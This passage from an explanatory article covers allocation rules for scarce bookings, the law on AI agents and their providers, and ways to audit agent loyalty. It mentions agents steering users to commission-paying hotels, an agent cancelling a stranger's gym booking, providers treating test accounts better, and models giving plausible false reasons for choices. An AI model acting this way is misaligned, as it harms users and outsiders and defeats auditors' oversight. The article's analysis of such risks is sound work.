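Resale also undermines the lottery. Hakimov and colleagues' system works because the winner can't pass her place to anyone else. If winners could sell tables for $80, even a 1 percent chance of winning would be worth 80 cents, which is more than it costs to tell an agent to enter. Another 9,000 people who didn't want to eat there might join the original 1,000. The chance of winning would fall to 1 percent, and most people who wanted a table would have to buy one from a winner. The tables would go to the people who paid most, as in an auction, but the winners would get the money instead of the restaurant.

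Some goods shouldn't be for sale even if a sale would suit both sides. Most countries ban the sale of kidneys, though many let two families exchange donors when each donor matches the other family's patient. Allowing swaps but not sales would also work well for scarce places. A driving-test agency could let learners swap dates through its own system without payment, like the three diners who traded tables. Nobody could buy an earlier date, and anyone without a real booking would have nothing to trade. The case against selling is much weaker for luxuries, such as a table at a fashionable restaurant.

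### Which rule suits which service

The best rule depends mainly on how much applicants differ in need, whether the service can check who turns up, and how soon it must fill a place.

| Service | Suitable rule | How agents could still get an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant tables released weeks ahead | Batch lottery with one entry per party, a name check at the door and an early cancellation deadline | Entering many restaurants' lotteries or borrowing friends' names |
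| Tables cancelled on the day | Draw among people who registered for that evening | Accepting faster, if the time to reply is short |
| Luxury places whose owner wants the income | Sealed-bid auction in which winners pay the highest losing bid | Holding back bids together |
| Visa and residence-permit appointments | Batch lottery with one entry per identity document, and another form of proof for people who lack one | Very little, beyond never missing a draw |
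| Driving tests | Batch lottery with ranked dates, extra tickets for long waits and unpaid swaps | Entering learners before they are ready |
| Medical appointments | Staff judge urgency, then draw lots among equally urgent patients, with requests by phone treated the same | Exaggerating symptoms |
| Gym classes and other places that the same people book often | Equal monthly credits that members can't sell | Bidding more cleverly, unless one program bids for everyone |

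## Legal duties of agents and their providers

A user whose agent books the wrong hotel, or picks a more expensive one because of a commission, would need a legal claim against a person or company, because she can't sue the agent itself. An allocation rule can stop a fast agent from beating slower people to a restaurant table, but it doesn't help her.

### Who has to honour the deal

Suppose a user asks for a refundable room in Portland, Maine, and her AI agent books a $480 nonrefundable one in Portland, Oregon. In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else and under their control. Software can't agree in that sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that US courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it.

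The contract is therefore between the hotel and the user, and she probably has to honour it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds. This is easy to show when the agent followed its instructions, but this user authorised a booking in a different city. The hotel would answer that it received her name and a working card, and couldn't have known what she had typed to her agent.

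Courts sometimes let people out of a contract if the other side knew, or should have known, about a mistake. A seller who reads an offer of $4,000 for her $80 bicycle should realize that something is wrong, but her agent may accept the offer before she reads it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault had led trading programs to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court considered what the winning side's programmer had known when he wrote the software. He hadn't known of any mistake, so the court ruled that the trading platform had been wrong to reverse the trades. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody programs its prices in advance.

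Businesses are also responsible for what their own software tells customers. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him, rejecting the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### Why the provider owes no automatic loyalty

A human travel agent who secretly took a commission to book a worse hotel would breach the legal duty of loyalty, which requires acting in another person's best interests and without undisclosed conflicts of interest. The duty comes with the legal relationship of agency. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would find this relationship between a user and the company that provides her AI agent, because the user would have to control what the company does for her. A user of Meta's Muse can tell it which hotel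 she wants, but Meta picks the model, writes its standing instructions and signs up its partners. A user with less control has a weaker legal claim to the provider's loyalty, even though she needs it more.

A company that promises to act only for its users might take on a legal duty to do so. It can avoid that duty by promising only access to software.

US consumer law offers some protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines call for disclosing connections that might affect how much weight people give an endorsement. But its AI cases in 2024 were about exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims for its "AI lawyer". Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC could use its power over unfair practices against agents that favour their providers, as it has against manipulative website design. It would have to show substantial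 harm that users couldn't reasonably avoid. A hidden loss of $10 per booking is easy to overlook, but it adds up to $20 million across two million bookings.

### Stanford's four obligations

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent to users. They list four obligations.

Two of them apply directly to the earlier example, in which hotel B costs $210, pays the provider a $21 commission and leaves the user $10 worse off than hotel A. The provider would have to disclose the commission. It would also have to make sure the agent didn't steer her towards the provider's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine her interests, and someone would have to decide whether $10 is material.

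The third obligation is to use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to another use. The user wouldn't have to show a loss to prove a breach. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client is no worse off. By the same reasoning, Amazon would need a shopper's consent before it used her "Buy for Me" purchases to decide which products to stock.

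The fourth is to get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as financial ones. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't want agents to ask before every action, because that would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

The duty would cover only tasks that a user delegates. Meta might owe a user loyalty while Muse booked her hotel, for example, but not while she scrolled through Instagram. The brief recommends starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. That makes the proposal more practical, but it might not at first cover the brief's own example of disloyalty, an agent that books an expensive partner hotel.

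### Problems with a duty of loyalty

A user's best interests can be hard to determine. Hotel B was the worse choice at $210 only because the user would pay no more than $20 extra for a quiet street. The provider could claim that she had seemed to value quiet at $40, and she might not be sure herself. Courts facing this uncertainty often ask whether a professional made a decision carefully and without a conflict of interest, rather than whether it turned out best. The same approach would work for agents if the provider kept good records.

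Complying with a duty of loyalty also costs money. A fixed cost such as an annual audit would burden small providers more than large ones, just as a flat fee for access to a website does. A law meant to protect people from Meta could therefore leave them with fewer alternatives to it. A lighter audit for small providers would reduce the problem, though small providers can steer their users too.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection in 2019 to a similar proposal for online platforms. A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from what harms users. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that health and finance companies manage both sets of duties, and that duties to patients and clients sometimes take priority. The experience of those industries is only partly reassuring, because they also have licensing, inspections and frequent lawsuits.

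Users of agents are unlikely to sue, since most will never discover a breach. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want providers to report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial losses. But a provider can report only what it notices or admits. It would probably notice if an agent emptied a user's bank account, but it might not consider a booking at a partner hotel an incident.

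The proposal also does little to protect outsiders, because the provider would owe all four obligations to the user. An agent that cancels a stranger's place on a gym waiting list, as Andrew's did, may still be loyal to its user. Human agents' loyalty has limits. For example, a lawyer can't forge evidence for a client. A law on AI agents would need similar limits, such as a ban on deceiving a clinic or interfering with other people's bookings. It would also have to set out what a provider owes two users who want the same table. If the provider put subscribers first, a non-paying user might claim that it had been disloyal to her.

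### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress, the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would create similar duties. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released it as a discussion draft on 29 June and then introduced it. The Congressional Record (2026) for 21 July lists it as S. 5051, with Warner as the only sponsor, and shows its referral to the Senate's commerce committee, although Genasci Smith and colleagues still called it a draft in August. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

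The June draft would let people choose a "custodial user agent", which is software they expressly authorise to act for them on a large online platform. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to maintain an interface that lets registered agents act on the same terms as their users.

Amazon could therefore no longer block agents just because it hadn't approved them. It could refuse an agent that failed to meet its security standards, but it would have to file those standards with the FTC and report the reason for each refusal. The agent's provider would get time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, and could appeal to the FTC. Amazon would also have to give rival agents access equivalent to what its own agents get. Davis Wright Tremaine, a US law firm, notes that the bill would create a separate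 access route for agents. The bill doesn't deal with agents like Perplexity's Comet, which operate the user's own browser.

Platforms could limit how often agents check a page and charge a reasonable fee above that limit. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of the draft act from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. A fee would help pay for the platform's servers. But providers might pass it on to users, and then users who paid more would get more checks.

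The right to use an agent would rarely help users get scarce places, because no restaurant, clinic or gym has anywhere near 50 million customers. Only a very large booking service would have to admit agents.

Providers would have to register with the FTC, possibly by certifying their own compliance at first. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate them. Someone who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider, so a person with OpenClaw on her home computer would apparently have to register. NIST would have 180 days to identify or write standards for checking an agent's identity and what it may do. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't require providers to follow those standards, and suggest making compliance a condition of registration.

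The table compares the two sets of duties.

| | Stanford proposal | June draft of the AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | First in sectors such as healthcare and finance | On platforms with more than 50 million US customers |
| Commissions | Provider must disclose them | No specific disclosure rule, but the agent can't benefit at the user's expense |
| Other uses of a user's data | Only with informed consent | No advertising, profiling or sale, even with consent |
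| Approval before acting | Required for certain high-stakes actions | No general rule, but the FTC could set special terms for some settings |
| Records | Not one of the four obligations | Agent must record its actions and show them to the user on request |

Under the draft, agents would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user. According to Warner's office, providers could charge users, show ads that don't rely on tracking them, and perhaps earn commissions from affiliate links, as long as they put users' interests first. If hotel B cost $195, for example, the agent could apparently book it and collect a $19.50 commission, because the user would be $5 better off than at hotel A.

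The draft forbids an agent to act in ways that "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but it defines a custodial user agent as software, and the commission goes to the company that runs the software. A court would probably read the clause to include the company, but Congress could easily clarify the wording.

An agent's duties can also conflict. It must follow the user's directions and avoid foreseeable harm to her, but it can't do both if she tells it to take out a payday loan at a ruinous rate. She can't resolve the conflict by accepting the risk, because the draft doesn't let users waive the duties by any form of consent. That rule sensibly stops providers from hiding a waiver in their terms of service, but it shouldn't stop an adult from making an informed choice that her agent considers unwise.

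Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user, or who pays when it misunderstands an instruction. The woman with a room in the wrong Portland would still have to argue with the hotel. The draft lets users, large platforms and agents complain to the FTC, but it doesn't mention outsiders like the stranger on the gym's waiting list.

Penalties could be large, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, and the maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule is more than $50,000 per violation. A provider that steered 1,000 users to worse hotels could in theory face over $50 million in penalties, even if each user had lost only $10. However, the FTC would first have to detect the steering. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, says that keeping agents faithful and verifying that they remain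 faithful is a very hard technical problem.

### Existing law in the UK

Regulators in the UK had to rely on general law when Meta launched Muse there on 24 November 2026. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, had talked with Meta for several weeks. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* that Meta had made its terms fairer as a result. The CMA didn't specify which clauses had changed, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). Users therefore can't tell whether Meta, for example, accepted more responsibility for mistaken bookings or changed something minor.

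The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, obtained a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme for Meta's Muse. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the scheme will let it examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. The ICO also told Meta that both users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. This is one of the few regulatory demands that cover people who don't use the agent, such as a dinner guest whose diet an agent passes on to a restaurant.

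Under the CMA's guidance, businesses are responsible for what their AI agents do, much as they are for what their staff do. The two regulators advised consumers to check an agent's privacy and memory settings, what it may do without approval, and what personal information it can see. These checks are sensible, but they would not show that the agent had passed over a cheaper hotel.

The strongest duty may come from financial law. The Financial Conduct Authority warned technology companies to assess whether their agents provide regulated services such as financial advice or payments, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). A company isn't exempt just because it calls itself a technology provider. UK investment firms already have to act in their clients' best interests, so a provider could owe its users something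 close to a duty of loyalty if its agent recommends investments, but not if it recommends ordinary goods such as kettles.

### Existing law in the EU

The EU has no general duty of loyalty for personal agents either. Under its AI Act, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. An agent that phones a restaurant in Paris should therefore identify itself, as the one that called Dave Strauss in London did when he asked. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but being steered into an overpriced hotel room probably isn't harmful enough. Its strictest rules apply to listed uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits or which emergency patients to treat first. A clinic's software could fall under those rules even if the patient's agent doesn't.

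Older consumer law may be more useful to someone whose agent has served her badly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires companies to disclose when a seller has paid for a higher place in search results. It is less clear whether this applies to an agent that presents a single hotel without showing the user its search results. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings, but only for services that the European Commission has designated. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission also promised to propose a Digital Fairness Act, aimed at manipulative design and similar practices.

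Shoppers in the EU can usually return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, which would undo many of an agent's mistakes. But hotel rooms, flights and restaurant bookings for a particular date are exempt. New EU product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026. They let people claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for paying too much.

### Laws against bots

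US law already bans some automated buying. The BOTS Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around the controls ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order in which people buy. It covers concerts, sports and similar public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't apply to restaurant tables, driving tests or medical appointments.

A personal agent could break the US BOTS Act by defeating a CAPTCHA or skipping an online queue, even to buy one concert ticket for its own user, because the Act doesn't apply only to resellers. UK rules on ticket bots are narrower and apply only when someone intends to make a profit. EU law bans traders from reselling tickets that they bought by using software to get around purchasing rules.

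New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since 2025, bars outside reservation services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. The ban covers resale sites like Appointment Trader, but it doesn't appear to cover a person who has an agent book one table in her own name and then eats there.

The provider's position is less certain. The law defines a reservation service broadly enough to include a company that arranges bookings for customers, as Muse and Instinct do. They could violate it by selling or promoting reservations. Charging a general subscription probably doesn't count as selling a table. A provider that charged $50 for each successful booking, or advertised that it could get people into 4 Charles Prime Rib, would be taking a greater risk.

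Neither law clearly forbids someone's agent from checking a page every 0.4 seconds for a single table. Resy can still ban this in its terms and close the account, as it did to the investor in New York. If other courts follow the appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity, Resy may struggle to use anti-hacking law against the agent's provider, but that depends on how the agent connects.

### How to audit loyalty

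All these duties are hard to enforce unless someone can detect disloyalty. The most direct method is a paired test, in which an auditor gives the agent the same request twice and changes only whether a hotel pays a commission. The cost of the conflict to users is

loss = average of (user's gain without the commission − user's gain with it)

An auditor needs many requests to detect whether payment changes an agent's choices. Suppose an agent picks hotel B in 50 percent of cases when B pays nothing and 55 percent when it pays. The auditor would need about 1,560 separate requests of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. For a jump from 50 to 60 percent, about 385 of each would be enough. An auditor could run these requests in an afternoon, but a user who books five hotels a year could never collect enough data alone.

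A regulator could order the provider to switch off its commissions for the test. Without such an order, researchers could recruit a few hundred hotels and have each toss a coin every week to decide whether to offer a commission. The provider might recognise test accounts and treat them better, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. To prevent this, the auditor could use volunteers' real accounts.

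Logs can show what a single user lost. According to PPC Land, Meta says that Muse shows a complete audit trail of its past and planned actions. The AI AGENT Act would require similar records. But a list of actions may show only that the agent booked hotel B. A useful log would also include the sites the agent searched and every hotel it found, with prices and commissions. An auditor could then compare the hotel the agent chose with the best one it rejected. If users lost an average of $10 when the agent chose hotels that pay commissions and $1 when it chose others, the provider would need to explain the difference.

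The log shouldn't rely on the model's account of its reasons, because a model can generate a plausible explanation for a choice that was due to a commission. The provider also mustn't be able to rewrite the log unnoticed. When the agent makes a booking, the provider could send the auditor a short code calculated from the log. Any later change to the log would produce a different code. Detailed logs are a privacy risk because they record everything a user considered and what she would have paid, so the auditor should probably see only a random sample, without names.

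A provider can also treat users on different plans differently, which both of these tests could miss. To check for this, the provider could give a random group of free users the paid version for a month and compare their prices and success rates with those of other free users. Comparing free users with existing subscribers isn't enough, because people who pay may book more expensive hotels anyway. For scarce places, the auditor could look for hidden priority. If a provider secretly gave each subscriber three lottery tickets, subscribers would succeed about three times as often as free users, which would show up over thousands of requests. Better service for paying users isn't necessarily disloyal, but free users should know how their service differs.

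Auditors also have conflicts of interest. Under the AI AGENT Act draft, a certification body couldn't get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform. But one that got a third from each of three providers would qualify. It would still have good reason not to upset them, and its certificate would create a presumption that they had complied. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments while collecting fees from the banks that sold them. The FTC could avoid a similar problem by charging every provider a fee and choosing the auditors itself.

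### Public and non-profit agents

Another way to avoid a provider's conflicts of interest is to have an organisation with fewer of them run the agent. The American non-profit Consumer Reports, which tests products, works with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on Loyal Agents, a project on legal and technical standards for agents that put consumers first.

Consumer Reports also acts for people through its app Permission Slip, which tells companies to delete a user's personal data or stop selling it. California's privacy law lets people appoint an authorised agent to make such requests and bars the agent from using their information for unrelated purposes. This restriction closely resembles the third obligation in Stanford's proposal, so legislators could build on an existing rule.

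Non-profits can have conflicts of interest too. Consumer Reports earns commissions when readers buy through some links on its site, and says the money supports its work. If it ran an agent, that agent would still need an audit, even though no shareholder would profit from steering users.

Governments could also pay for independent agents. The United States has funded counsellors who help people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, compare private plans, while insurance brokers may earn commissions from the plans they sell. An agent could do similar work to the counsellors for far more people. But the body that pays benefits shouldn't also run the agent that helps people claim them, because it would save money whenever the agent missed one.

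Loyalty doesn't guarantee a good result, either. If an agent cost $3 a month per user to run, serving a million people would cost $36 million a year, so a charity would be tempted to use a cheap model. In the experiments with simulated markets, small open-weight models were among the easiest to manipulate. A charity's agent could therefore be loyal and still pay more for a bicycle than a better commercial agent would.

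Independent agents are therefore likely to be most useful where loyalty matters more than hard bargaining, as in comparing insurance plans or filling in a benefits form. They make less sense when people are competing for scarce places. If a government funded an agent to compete for its own driving tests, it would be spending money to help one learner get a test ahead of another, when it could allocate the tests by lottery.
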